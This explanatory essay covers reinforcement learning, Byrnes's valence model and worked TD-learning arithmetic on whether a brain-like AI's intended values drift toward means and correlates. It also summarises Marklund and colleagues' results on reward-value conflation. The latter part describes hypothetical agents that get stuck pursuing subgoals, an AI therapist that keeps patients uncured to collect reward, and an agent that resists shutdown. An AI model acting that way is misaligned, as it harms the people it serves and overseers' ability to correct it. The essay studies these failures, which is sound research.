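# How reward learning spreads value to predictors and means, and whether well-chosen values would drift

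## Reward, value and the valence of concepts

Reinforcement learning, studied in psychology, neuroscience and computer science, is how animals and machines learn by trial and error what brings them reward. It may explain why people want money, which by itself provides neither food nor warmth. Babies don't want money, but adults spend much of their lives working for it, and a few keep hoarding it long after they could have any use for more. People come to want money during their lifetimes, and on one account they do so because it so often comes before food, comfort and other people's good opinion.

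The same mechanism raises a question about AI. If engineers built a machine that learns roughly as a brain does, and managed to make it care about the right thing, would it keep caring about that thing? Or would its concern shift, over years of learning, to money, influence, to-do lists and other means of achieving it?

### Reward and value

Reward, in the technical sense, is a signal that scores the present moment. In animals, evolved circuits produce this signal, scoring eating when hungry as good and pain as bad. In a machine, programmers write the reward function, code that takes in what is happening and returns a number.

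Value is the learner's estimate of the reward still to come from the present situation (the "state") or, in a brain, from the present thought. The critic is the part of a learning system that makes these estimates.

*Value Learning through Reinforcement* (Daw and Tobler, 2014) uses American football to show the difference between reward and value. Points are the reward. Most plays score none but move the ball, and field position has value because a team near the opponent's end zone can expect more points than a team near its own. Value can also drop without any punishment. If a waiter clears away a glass with a few sips of wine left in it, the drinker's expected reward for the evening drops by those few sips.

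The standard learning rule for a critic is temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step, the learner adds the reward it just received to its estimate for the new state, usually discounted slightly for the delay. The difference between this total and its estimate for the previous state is the TD error. The learner raises the earlier estimate if the total is higher and lowers it if the total is lower. A football team using this rule could learn from its improved field position that a play was good, without waiting for the game to end.

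In temporal-difference (TD) learning, a state can gain value from the state that follows it, even when no reward arrives. Daw and Tobler give the example of a Pavlovian experiment in which a dog learns that a bell means food. The experimenter then plays a click before the bell, without giving food, and the dog comes to salivate at the click. An older theory, the Rescorla–Wagner model, compares only the reward the animal expected on a trial with the reward it got. On these trials the bell makes the dog expect food and none comes, so the model wrongly predicts that the click will gain no positive value. TD learning predicts the result correctly because the bell has acquired value of its own, which it can pass on to the click. On this account, money gains value in the same way, though it is several steps removed from rewards such as food.

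The activity of dopamine neurons also supports the rule. These neurons fire when an animal gets a reward it did not expect, and their firing dips when an expected reward fails to come. After the animal is trained, they fire when it sees the picture that predicts the reward. Daw and Tobler show that a TD error would behave the same way.

Reward and value have different origins, though they are easy to confuse because a well-trained critic's estimates look much like a list of what the creature likes. Evolution or programmers set the reward function at the start, while experience keeps changing the values. A value is a forecast of reward, so it can be wrong. Since a learner chooses by value, what it pursues on a given day depends on estimates that may be out of date or that it formed during an unrepresentative period of its life.

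### Thoughts that stay and thoughts that go

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has extended this picture from states of the world to thoughts. In the model that Byrnes (2023) sets out in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, one part of the brain, the Thought Generator, produces thoughts, which include plans, memories, things seen and ways of looking at them. Another part gives each thought a valence, a single number for how appealing or aversive it is. When the valence is positive, the thought stays and grows stronger, and if it includes a plan to move, the muscles are likely to carry it out. When the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. For example, someone who thinks "I could open the window right now" will probably get up and do it if the thought has positive valence, and will drop the idea if the valence is negative.

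Byrnes compares this to how a bacterium steers. It swims straight while things are going well and tumbles off in a random direction when they are not. He suspects that human valence descends from a similar control signal in worm-like ancestors that lived 600 million years ago.

Valence in this sense belongs to a thought, and the same action can appear in thoughts of opposite valence. Going to the gym appeals to someone who thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and repels them a second later when they think of the gym as loud, cold and smelly. Valence is also different from pleasure. Someone who feels cold and walks upstairs for a sweater gets no particular pleasure from the stairs. They keep climbing because they are thinking "I'm getting a sweater", and that thought includes the expected warmth.

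In reinforcement learning terms, valence is a mixture of reward and value. It resembles reward when pain lowers it immediately, and it resembles value when a walk to the shop appeals because it leads to candy.

Byrnes defines valence so that people do a thing exactly when the thought of doing it has positive valence, and he says this should sound almost like a tautology. Everyday behaviour therefore can't refute the claim or count as evidence for it. Only the anatomical part, that the brain has one signal through which all these evaluations pass, could turn out to be false.

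### Innate drives and learned guesses

The sequel, *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023), gives two sources for a thought's valence. One is an innate drive active at that moment. When a hungry person bites into a sandwich, circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain, mark whatever the person is then thinking about as good. Byrnes supposes that there are probably hundreds of such drives, including social ones related to compassion, revenge and the wish to be liked or admired.

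The other source of valence is a guess. The brain keeps learning to predict a new thought's valence from the valence of past thoughts. If no drive overrides this guess, it becomes the thought's valence, which Byrnes calls a self-fulfilling prophecy.

A goal such as "get out of debt" is made up of concepts that a person learned from life, such as debt and interest. A drive, by contrast, is a small mechanism, built by the genome, that produces certain signals in certain conditions and does not involve the concept of debt. Yet Byrnes holds that the wish to get out of debt must trace back to such drives, however indirectly. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he supports this with the example of MuZero, a game-playing program. If its reward were permanently fixed at zero, it would produce random moves forever, because there would be no reward for its values to estimate.

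Byrnes says the guess learns in a way that has "some relation" to TD learning. A thought that has always had a certain valence will tend to get it again. If opening Twitter often leads straight to a notification that somebody liked a post, the valence of the idea of opening Twitter moves towards that of the notification. Byrnes adds that the same happens when one thought regularly leads to another inside the head. So an idea could in principle become more or less appealing to a person lying in bed, depending on which thoughts keep following it. This would matter a great deal for a machine that spends much of its time thinking.

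### How a concept comes to have valence

To somebody who likes the moon, coolness seems to be a property of the moon itself, because it feels cool to them whenever they look at it or even imagine it. Byrnes considers this an illusion. The person's brain has learned a rule of thumb that raises the valence of any thought in which the concept "moon" is active. Hardly anyone ever thinks of the moon and nothing else, so the concept usually affects valence as part of a larger thought. It raises the valence of "I'm looking at the moon" and "someday I'll visit the moon", and to some extent that of a plan to buy a telescope.

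A concept's valence, in other words, is what the concept contributes to the thoughts that contain it. Byrnes proposes as a simple model that the contributions add up:

valence of a thought ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Each v is the valence of one piece of the thought, and each w is a weight that depends on how much attention that piece gets. When a person thinks of a teddy bear on their bed, the valence of the thought depends on their feelings about that particular bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things and things on the bed.

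An obvious objection is that adding up the valences of a thought's parts gives many thoughts the wrong sign. People can enjoy the idea of a hated enemy's defeat, and people who hate traffic like the idea of avoiding it. In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote his answer, and the new version of *Valence & Normativity* separates two quantities that the old one had not clearly distinguished. The guessed valence is the learned estimate, and only this has to be roughly a sum of parts. The actual valence determines whether the thought stays. The two are usually equal because the brain defers to the guess. When an innate drive overrides the guess, the actual valence can be anything, and predicting it requires studying that drive. The pleasure in an enemy's defeat would be such an override, from a social drive. The traffic case may need no special treatment, since a person who plans to avoid traffic is probably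 picturing clear roads.

Byrnes admits that he may not have sorted out all the details, and he thinks parts of the answer are probably "infohazards", meaning knowledge that could do harm if it spread. Allowing overrides also makes the sum-of-parts claim hard to test until someone specifies independently what each drive responds to, because anyone can attribute a thought whose valence differs from the sum of its parts to an override.

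Still, the distinction is useful because it shows where values could drift. The guess learns from actual valence. An override brings in new information from the drives, which corrects the guess if it is wrong. Between overrides, the actual valence is just the guess itself, so the guess is learning from its own output. How far it could drift in those periods depends on how long they last and how the learning rule treats them.

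### A hypothesis, and a machine nobody has built

All this is a hypothesis about the brain. The dopamine recordings are good evidence that brains compute something like a TD error over simple cues and rewards, but much weaker evidence that every human thought is kept or dropped according to a single number, or that the valence of "justice" spreads in the same way as the value of a bell. Byrnes calls the account simplified, and he thinks the brain has further, narrower reinforcement learning systems, for instance for fine control of movement.

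Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* praises Byrnes's wider theory, which divides the brain into a subsystem that learns from experience and another that steers it, as a "remarkable synthesis", though the scientist who wrote the essay had been thinking along similar lines since 2016. Byrnes also holds that the cortex starts out more or less blank, which most evolutionary psychologists would reject, according to his own rough survey of the field. If they are right and people are born with some concepts, human values may have supports that a machine that starts without any concepts would lack.

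Brain-like AI here means a hypothetical AI that learns within its own lifetime as a brain does, with a critic, a reward function and a world-model, which is a learned picture of how things work that it can use to predict and plan. In the *New version* of his introduction, Byrnes calls the brain's algorithm "yet-to-be-invented" and puts today's language models in a different class. He expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, but says it might take more or less time. Its source code would include a reward function, which the programmers could write however they liked.

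### Means, correlates and drift

Suppose someone does build this system, and it starts with a strong positive valence on the right concept. That concept is the anchor, the thing its designers meant it to value, such as human flourishing. The system will repeatedly think about other things together with the anchor. Some are means, which help to bring the anchor about, as money and to-do lists often do. Others are correlates, which accompany the anchor without helping to bring it about. For the moon-lover, a telescope is a means of seeing the moon, while the smell of damp grass on clear nights is a correlate because it doesn't help make the moon visible.

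The learned guess, as Byrnes describes it, has no obvious way to distinguish a means from a correlate. It depends on what occurs with or just before something else, and damp grass may accompany the moon as reliably as the telescope does. The world-model does contain the difference, since the moon-lover knows that watering the lawn will not help. A large part of the dispute is about whether this knowledge constrains the guess.

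Valence can also flow out of the anchor. Byrnes's gym-goer, who alternates between thinking about the resolution and thinking about the noise, may come to find the noise a little less off-putting and the resolution a little less inspiring. An anchor that a system thinks about mostly during tedious work could lose valence in the same way.

It is not in itself a problem for a means to become attractive. A parent who thinks about overtime all day and hardly ever about the children may still be working for the children, and would drop the overtime as soon as it stopped helping them. Drift is a lasting shift in what a system pursues, away from the anchor and towards means or correlates. It would show if the parent kept working overtime after it had stopped helping the children.

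Hoarding money is a less clear example of drift in human values than it seems. If people have an innate drive to feel admired, and wealth brings admiration, then a miser's money may still be bringing reward every day. The high value the miser places on it would accurately predict that reward, so the miser's values would not have drifted.

Byrnes doubts that human moral reflection has to settle anywhere in particular, because once a person starts to like a certain way of thinking, that liking changes all their later thinking. This gives some reason to worry about where a mind of this sort would end up. He also describes something that could work against drift. A smoker who wants to quit dislikes their own urge to smoke, meaning that the thought "I feel like smoking" has a negative valence of its own. A machine that valued its anchor might similarly come to dislike its growing fondness for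 money, if it noticed in time.

Designers could fail earlier, by writing the wrong reward function and getting a machine that never cared about people. That is a separate danger, and the one Byrnes writes about most. The question here is whether an anchor that is right at the start keeps controlling the machine's values as it learns.

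## Calculating how value spreads from one concept to another

Temporal-difference learning is simple enough to work through by hand, and a few small examples are enough to show when a learner's values keep up with reward and when they don't. The rule has two lines:

TD error = reward + discount factor × value of what comes next − present value

new value = present value + learning rate × TD error

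The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. Daw and Tobler rearrange the second line into a weighted average of the old estimate and the value implied by the latest experience. With a learning rate of 0.5, the two have equal weight, so each new experience halves the influence of every earlier one. Programmers usually choose much lower rates, but 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple.

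### A job, money and a meal

Suppose a learner does a job, gets money for it and spends the money on a meal. The meal brings a reward of 1 and ends the round. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the job and the money both start with a value of 0. These numbers and the other worked numbers below illustrate the rule and are not measurements of any brain or machine.

In the first round, the job leads to money, which has no value yet, so there is no error and the job's value stays at 0. Then the money leads to the meal. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and money's value rises by half of that, to 0.5. In the second round, the job leads to money, which is now worth 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the job's value rises by half of that, to 0.225.

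| Round | Value of money | Value of the job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.89 |
| In the long run | 1 | 0.9 |

The job never brings any reward itself. It gets all its value from money, one round after money does, and its final value is slightly lower than money's because the job comes one step earlier. The final values are accurate forecasts of the reward to come, and a learner without them would have no reason to go to work.

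### When money stops buying meals

If the link is then cut, the learner still gets paid but the money buys nothing. What happens next depends on how the learner responds when no reward arrives.

One kind of learner registers a reward of zero. The error for money is then 0 − 1 = −1, and money's value halves each round, from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. The job's value lags behind and is still 0.45 after three rounds without reward, so for a while this learner values the work more than the pay, though both values are falling toward zero.

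Another kind of learner uses its own estimate as the target when it receives no reward signal. It estimated that money was worth 1, so the target is 1 and the error is 1 − 1 = 0. After a thousand rounds without a reward signal, money is still worth 1 and the job 0.9.

This second learner's mistake also spreads to new concepts. Suppose it finds a new job after the link has broken. Because the job leads to money, and money still has a value of 1, the job's value rises to 0.45, 0.675 and 0.79 on its way to 0.9, even though the job has never produced a meal. In the learner that registers zeros, the job's value also rises to 0.45, but it stays there for a round and then falls to 0.34 and 0.23 as money loses its value.

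This detail determines whether drift corrects itself. If the learner registers the zero, each attempt to live off worthless money lowers the value it assigns to money, so the more it acts on its mistake, the faster the mistake shrinks. A learner that defers to its own guess can keep acting on the mistake forever without learning from it.

Links in real life are more often unreliable than broken. If a meal is worth 1 and money buys one only one time in ten, a learner that registers the failures will value money at about 0.1 on average. A learner that ignores the failures updates only on the successes and ends up valuing money at 1, ten times too high. It has learned how good the meal is when money buys one, rather than how much reward to expect from money.

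Byrnes's model of the brain contains both kinds of learning, one when an innate drive overrides the guess and the other between overrides. The model therefore needs an account of when an absence counts as a signal. If the brain has been preparing the gut for a meal and no food has come after a while, a hard-wired circuit can stop the preparations, and the brain adjusts its guess. It is much less clear what circuit would detect the absence of justice or human flourishing.

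Values can still change under deferring, because when the mind moves on to a different thought, that thought's value becomes the target. If a shopper comes home with nothing and thinks "that was pointless", and this thought has a low value, the value of money will fall a little. The estimate stays the same only while the learner keeps thinking the same thought or cycles through thoughts that all have high values already.

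### Features that appear together

Calculating how value spreads to correlates requires a slightly more complex critic. The simplest one that fits Byrnes's sum-of-parts model adds up the values of all the features present, compares the total with what happens, and corrects each of those values by the same amount.

In the moon-lover example, seeing the moon brings a reward of 1, and the grass is always damp on those nights. Both features start with a value of 0. On the first night the error is 1, and each feature gains 0.5. Their values now add up to 1, which matches the reward, so there is no error on later nights. The damp grass keeps half the credit for as long as the moon and damp grass appear together.

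Seeing the moon and the grass apart corrects this, but slowly. On a damp night with no moon, the grass predicts 0.5 and no reward comes, so the grass's value drops to 0.25. On the next moonlit night the total is 0.75, the error is 0.25, and each feature gains 0.125, which puts the moon at 0.625 and the grass at 0.375. If the two kinds of night keep alternating, the grass loses a quarter of its value per cycle. After ten cycles, the grass is at about 0.03 and the moon at about 0.97. This assumes the learner records the moonless night as a zero.

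The final values also depend on the starting values. Both features get the same correction when they appear together, so the difference between their values can't change. If the moon starts at 0.6 and the grass at 0, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. If the grass starts at 0.8 and the moon at 0.2, the total is already right, so neither value changes.

Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, proved the general version of this. Earlier proofs assumed that no feature could be calculated from the others. Without that assumption, there may be infinitely many ways to divide the credit. Wang and Zhang showed that the learner's estimates still settle, and that all these divisions give the same total value in practically every situation the learner meets. In the smoothed version of the rule that they used for the proof, the final division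 depends on where the learner started. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, then worked out how quickly the learner approaches these solutions.

This is good for prediction, but it leaves open what the learner comes to care about. Two learners could make identical forecasts throughout their training, while one puts all the value on the anchor and the other puts half of it on a correlate. Their ordinary experience wouldn't reveal the difference, but it would appear once one of them could produce the correlate without the anchor, for example by watering the lawn. Wang and Zhang also give reasons to think that redundant features are normal. Nobody can guarantee that the features a neural network builds are independent, or check whether they are when observations arrive one after another over a long life.

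### Blocking, and how the anchor can lose value

If the anchor has its full value before the correlate appears, the correlate gains no value, an effect psychologists call blocking. For example, if the moon is already worth 1 when the moon-lover first notices the grass, the total is right from the start, so the error is zero and the grass stays at 0.

*The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which monkeys learned that one cue meant juice. The researchers then added a second cue alongside it without changing the amount of juice. The monkeys also saw a pair of new cues, again with the same juice. When the researchers later presented cues one at a time, the monkeys responded more to a cue from the new pair than to the added cue, and their dopamine neurons fired only for the former. In a similar experiment with rats, researchers used light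 to activate dopamine neurons when the expected reward came. The rats then did learn about the added cue, which is good evidence that the prediction error causes the learning and doesn't merely accompany it.

Some psychologists instead think that animals do learn about a blocked cue but respond to it less because they compare it with the stronger cue. In some experiments, animals began responding to the blocked cue after experimenters repeatedly presented the stronger one without reward. Nasser and colleagues call the evidence for this view contradictory, and they think the rat experiment counts against it. If this view is right, correlates could hold value that shows only once the anchor weakens, which the simple critic does not predict.

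Blocking suggests that giving an anchor its full value early would help protect it. The protection is only partial if the anchor doesn't yet fully predict the outcome. For example, if the anchor is at 0.8 and the outcome is worth 1, the anchor and its correlate split the remaining 0.2 equally, and the correlate ends at 0.1.

The same arithmetic can take value away from the anchor. Suppose the anchor is worth 1, and praise is also worth 1 because of what it has led to elsewhere. If they occur together and the reward is 1, the critic's prediction is 2, so the error is −1 and each drops to 0.5. The anchor loses half its value even though it is as rewarding as before. Psychologists call this over-expectation. Nasser and colleagues describe it in animals, where two cues that each predict one food pellet both lose value when the experimenter presents them together with a single pellet. The anchor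 recovers if it next appears alone with its usual reward, but it may not recover if the learner always meets it alongside other good things.

### Features that come first

Blocking fails if the new feature comes before the anchor instead of alongside it. A forecast of clear skies arrives before the moon is up, so the moon isn't yet there to block it. The forecast leads to something worth 1, and its value rises to 0.45, 0.675 and 0.79 on the way to 0.9. Daw and Tobler report experiments confirming that the animal learns about the new cue if it is shifted slightly earlier. Means usually come before the thing they are a means to, so blocking mostly keeps correlates from gaining value and does little to stop means from gaining it.

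An earlier feature can take value from a later one if it stays in mind until the reward arrives. Suppose the learner thinks of money, then of money and the meal together, and then gets its reward of 1. The thought of money alone should be worth 0.9, and the thought of both should be worth 1. A critic that adds the values of the features in mind can match both numbers only by giving money 0.9 and the meal 0.1. Even if the meal starts at 1 and money at 0, the learning rule moves them to these values. At a learning rate of 0.5, the meal falls to 0.78, 0.61 and 0.48 over the first three rounds. By the end of learning, the concept of a meal has lost nine tenths of its value, even though every forecast is exactly right.

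An occasional free meal would push the meal's value back up, since a meal without money would then bring a reward of 1, but not far enough to fix this. The critic can't fit all three values, 0.9 for money alone, 1 for both together, and 1 for the meal alone, with only two numbers. If the three situations are equally common and the learning rate is small, the rule settles at about 0.86 for money and 0.57 for the meal. A learner offered either money or a meal would take the money, although the meal is worth more.

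Here the means has ended up with more value than the end it serves. This happens because the critic has too few features to value all three cases correctly, even though the link between means and end is intact and the learner registers every reward correctly. A third feature for "money and a meal together" would fix this, with money at 0.9, the meal at 1 and the combination at −0.9. Brains probably have many such compound concepts. How much this problem would affect a brain-like critic depends on how rich its concepts are, which nobody knows.

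Researchers have long known about the underlying problem. In *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, Weaver and Baxter (1999) built systems with two or three states in which a learner starts by choosing perfectly, applies a common form of TD learning with an additive critic, and ends up choosing worse. They found the same problem in backgammon. They point out that TD learning is designed to bring each estimate close to the true value, but choices depend on which state the learner ranks higher, so small errors can reverse the ranking. They proposed training the critic on comparisons between states instead, and proved that this steadily improves the learner's choices in the two-state system.

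### Spread along a train of thought

So far, value has moved along sequences of events. According to *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, it also spreads along a train of thought. The same arithmetic works there.

Byrnes describes a gym-goer whose thoughts flip between a New Year's resolution and the noise of the gym. We can give the resolution a valence of +1 and the noise −1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no discount, since the thoughts follow each other within a second or so. When the resolution leads to the noise, the resolution's valence drops to 0.8. When the noise leads back to the resolution, the noise's valence rises to −0.82. After ten trips there and back, the valences are about 0.08 and −0.17, and if the person keeps going, both will converge near −0.05.

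Byrnes claims only a slight shift in each. He also thinks a second process runs at the same time, in which the world-model changes its associations between the two ideas, so the size of the effect in a real brain is unknown. In the arithmetic, the meeting point depends on the starting values, the learning rate and which thought came first, and it contains no information about the gym.

The same thing would happen to an anchor, such as human flourishing, and a dull means, such as a to-do list. Suppose flourishing starts with a value of 1 and the list with a value of 0, and a machine's thoughts go back and forth between them with no reward coming in. After ten trips, flourishing has a value of 0.54 and the list has a value of 0.42.

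Rewards from outside separate the two values again, by an amount that depends on how often those rewards come. Suppose that each idea sometimes receives a reward directly, 1 for flourishing and 0 for the list. If half of all updates come from reward and half from the other idea, the values settle at about 0.67 for flourishing and 0.33 for the list. If nine updates in ten come from the other idea, they settle at about 0.53 and 0.47. A machine that thinks a great deal and seldom gets feedback from its reward function would be nearer to the second case, or would have values much closer together still.

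The order of thoughts also matters, because a thought's value changes according to what follows it, not what came before. Flourishing loses value when thoughts alternate between it and the list. If the list regularly leads to flourishing but flourishing hardly ever leads back to the list, the list gains value and flourishing loses almost none.

This also partly answers whether knowledge of cause and effect can limit the value that correlates gain. The rule itself doesn't use causal information, but the world-model helps determine which thought comes next. If someone considers watering the lawn and then pictures a wet lawn under an empty sky, that dull thought lowers the value of the idea. Causal knowledge therefore restrains the guess only when the learner actually thinks about it.

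Imagination can even increase a concept's value without any reward. A standard example in the theory uses a single feature that appears once in one state and twice in the next. A daydream with this structure goes from "I have some savings" to "my savings have doubled", and no reward ever comes. If one unit of savings has value v, the second thought is worth 2v, or 1.8v after applying a discount factor of 0.9. The error is 0.8v, so at a learning rate of 0.1 each repetition raises v by 8%, and ten repetitions more than double it. If the daydreamer also imagines what happens after the doubling each time, and registers that nothing does, v falls by 40% at that step, which more than cancels the increase. The value keeps growing only if the learner keeps replaying the doubling and leaves out what follows.

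Learning is off-policy when the learner updates on a different mix of steps from the one its own behaviour would produce. For example, a mind that keeps replaying its favourite scenes learns from a biased sample of its experience. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) restates the standard results that, with an additive critic, basic TD learning converges on-policy but may diverge off-policy. In a well-known counterexample by Baird, the estimates grow without limit even though the critic's features could represent the true values perfectly. Later algorithms, such as gradient-corrected TD learning, address this problem, but whether brains use anything like them is a separate question.

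### Holding the anchor fixed

Many of these problems involve the anchor losing value, so an obvious remedy is to fix its value permanently at 1 and let learning change only the other values. With a discount factor of 0.9, a concept that always comes one step before the anchor then reaches a value of 0.9. At two steps the value is 0.81, and at three it is about 0.73. In general, a concept that always comes n steps before the anchor reaches the discount factor raised to the power n. If it leads to the anchor only half the time, it reaches half that value.

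So in a simple chain, the value of a means can approach the anchor's value but can't equal it, and the defence of one proposal for brain-like AI relies on this gap. The size of the gap depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, a concept three steps before the anchor reaches a value of 0.97. A designer who wants a machine to plan for the long term has to choose a discount factor close to 1, which makes the gap very small, and with no discount the gap disappears.

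The number of steps is also hard to control. At 0.99 per step, a means a hundred steps before the anchor would get only 0.37 of the anchor's value if value had to travel back through every step. But if a mind goes straight from thinking about the means to thinking about the anchor, the hundred steps become one. Something like this seems to happen when people climb the stairs to get a sweater. The idea of getting it stays in mind, so the warmth at the end can reinforce that idea directly instead of passing back through each stair.

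Means can outrank a fixed anchor in two further ways. First, their values can add up. A critic that assigns 0.97 each to money, influence and computing power will value a new plan involving all three at 2.91, nearly three times the anchor's value, until experience with the combination lowers the estimate. Second, a means can legitimately be worth more than the anchor. At a discount factor of 0.9, a steady supply of one meal per step is worth 10, while a single meal is worth 1. A learner that gave up one meal to secure the supply would be tracking reward faithfully, even though an observer might think it had stopped caring about food.

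Fixing the anchor also doesn't test whether the means still work. If thoughts of money keep leading to thoughts of flourishing, money keeps its value of 0.9 even if none of it is spent on anyone's flourishing any more. The learner would need another signal to detect that change, such as an outcome that its reward function scores or a sober thought about the consequences.

### When the rule tracks reward and when it drifts

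The proofs of convergence hold under fairly strict conditions. Wang and Zhang assume that the learner's behaviour doesn't change while it learns, that rewards and features stay within bounds, and that each kind of situation occurs with a stable frequency over the long run. They also assume that the learning rate shrinks over time, but not too fast. A real agent breaks the first condition as soon as it acts on what it has learned, because its behaviour then changes, and so do its experiences.

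The shrinking learning rate lets the estimates settle, but it also makes an experienced learner slow to revise them. If the rate shrinks so that the value is a plain average of all past experience, a learner that has used money successfully a thousand times needs a thousand failures to halve money's value. A learner with a constant rate of 0.5 needs only one failure, but its estimates keep fluctuating.

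The mathematics therefore predicts faithful tracking, in which means gain value while they work and lose it when they stop working, if the learner meets five conditions. It must register the absence of reward as a zero, keep returning to each situation, and keep learning fast enough to notice when the world changes. It must also sometimes encounter its anchor and the correlates separately, and its critic needs enough features to represent the difference between them.

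The same mathematics predicts drift for a learner that spends long stretches learning only from its own guesses, especially if its thoughts keep alternating between the anchor and the means. It also predicts drift when a correlate never appears without the anchor, when the critic is too simple to distinguish a means from what it brings about, or when the learner rehearses some steps of a story far more often than they would actually occur. A brain-like AI's values could drift or stay stable, depending on how its designers handle the moments when the reward function provides no signal.

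## What is proved about agents rewarded for means

Drift would matter less if an agent that had come to value money for its own sake still spent it well. Researchers have proved results about a related case, in which the mistake is in the reward function rather than the critic. They have shown that a slight mistake of this kind can ruin an agent's behaviour, but also that even a very large bonus for means can leave behaviour unchanged if the designers add it in the right way.

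### Mixing reward with value

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that can't tell the two cases apart may assign reward to vegetables when it should assign it to health.

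The true reward function scores what the person wants for its own sake. The agent works from a proxy, a reward function that somebody wrote or a machine learned in an attempt to capture the true one. The proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

Here β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. At β = 1 the proxy is the value function. The value of a state is the undiscounted total by which an optimal agent's rewards from that state onwards exceed the long-run average.

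Marklund and colleagues analyse an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and arrives in a middle state, where the reward is −1. It can stay there and receive −1 again on each step, or move on to the goal, where it receives a large reward M and is sent back to the common state.

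If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move spends about 100 steps in the common state for each visit to the goal, so it earns 99 every 102 steps, an average of 0.97 per step. No policy (a rule for what to do in each state) does better. The worst policy is to go to the middle state and stay there, which averages −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy is right everywhere except that it credits the middle state with M/20, or 5. Staying there scores 5 per step, while moving on scores 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays in the middle state forever, and its true average reward is −1. Any credit above about 0.99, roughly 1% of the goal's reward, has this effect.

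Very little conflation is enough to produce that credit. With the common state's value set at 0, the middle state has a value of about 97 and the goal about 99. These values are accurate, since an agent in the middle state is one step away from a reward of 100. But the middle state itself has the lowest reward of the three, −1. Mixing about 2% of the value function into the reward raises the middle state's score to 0.99, and the agent gets stuck.

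The general result, Theorem 1, is that for any degree of conflation, the agent does as badly as possible if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. The environment is chosen to suit the amount of conflation, so the theorem doesn't show that every slight mistake is disastrous in every environment. For example, with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a proxy with 1% conflation still sends the agent on to the goal.

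### When a slight mixture does great harm

Marklund and colleagues trace this sensitivity to two properties of the environment. First, some states have a high reward but the agent can't visit them often. Second, other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, although their reward is well below average. The first property is easy to vary in the example by changing ε while keeping M at 100:

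| Chance of leaving the common state at each try | Best average reward | Conflation needed to trap the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 8.25 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 24.75 | 58% |
| 1 | 33 | no amount is enough |

In the last row, the agent can reach the goal every third step. This is often enough to compete with staying in the middle state, so even a proxy identical to the value function doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

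A less abstract case is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A reward function learned from transcripts of good therapy might reward the short abstentions themselves. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI would earn more proxy reward by continuing to induce one-minute abstentions than by curing the patient. Marklund and colleagues expect a well-meaning company to notice this and patch it, but they worry that the AI would then pursue some other means, which would need another patch.

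The other case concerns shutdown. Suppose a person wants an agent to shut itself down, and the proxy gives some reward for steps towards shutting down. The agent can collect that reward indefinitely only if it stays on. Here the resistance to shutdown comes from a reward for approaching it, whereas the usual argument is that an agent would resist because staying on helps with almost any goal.

It is uncertain how far this result generalises, because the proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues think their definition is probably too strict for real learned reward functions, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, but they point to Atari agents that stalled at a subgoal as a case with the same pattern. They use "severe" to mean the worst average available in the example, which is only about 2 points per step below the best. How bad the worst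 average is depends on the environment.

### How people's choices turn value into reward

Conflation could be rare in reward functions that designers write with care, but designers often have a machine learn the reward function from people's choices, and the standard method is prone to conflation. A person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The method then finds the reward function that best explains the choices, on the assumption that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to choose the higher total.

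But people also care about what happens after the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe someone who compares clips of chess games and often picks the one in which the opponent loses a queen. The person wants only to win, and likes the capture because it makes winning more likely. In their model, people judge a clip by the reward within it plus the value of the state it ends in.

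If people do choose this way, the standard method can conflate reward with value completely (β = 1). Suppose each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state. The reward for that state is the same in both clips, so it cancels, and the choice depends only on the values of the two end states. Marklund and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward function then equals the value function plus a constant.

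In the three-state example, the agent would then receive about 97 per step for staying in the middle state and less than 2 per step for moving on. Even a small goal reward can trap the agent there, since at ε = 0.01 anything above about 1.01 is enough. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the method recovers a mixture of reward and value, which may still trap the agent.

Marklund and Van Roy proposed a theoretical remedy, which is to fit two functions to the choices, one for reward and one for value. They proved that, under their assumptions, this recovers the correct reward function even if the people have false beliefs about the world. They tried it on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but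 the method recovered the same reward function from both.

Roughly 15,000 comparisons brought the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. Comparing clips that end in the same state sped up learning, because the values then cancel. But an error of 0.1 may be too large in a sensitive environment. In the three-state example with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, rescaled to the same range, an error of 0.02 at the middle state traps the agent.

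### Paying for progress

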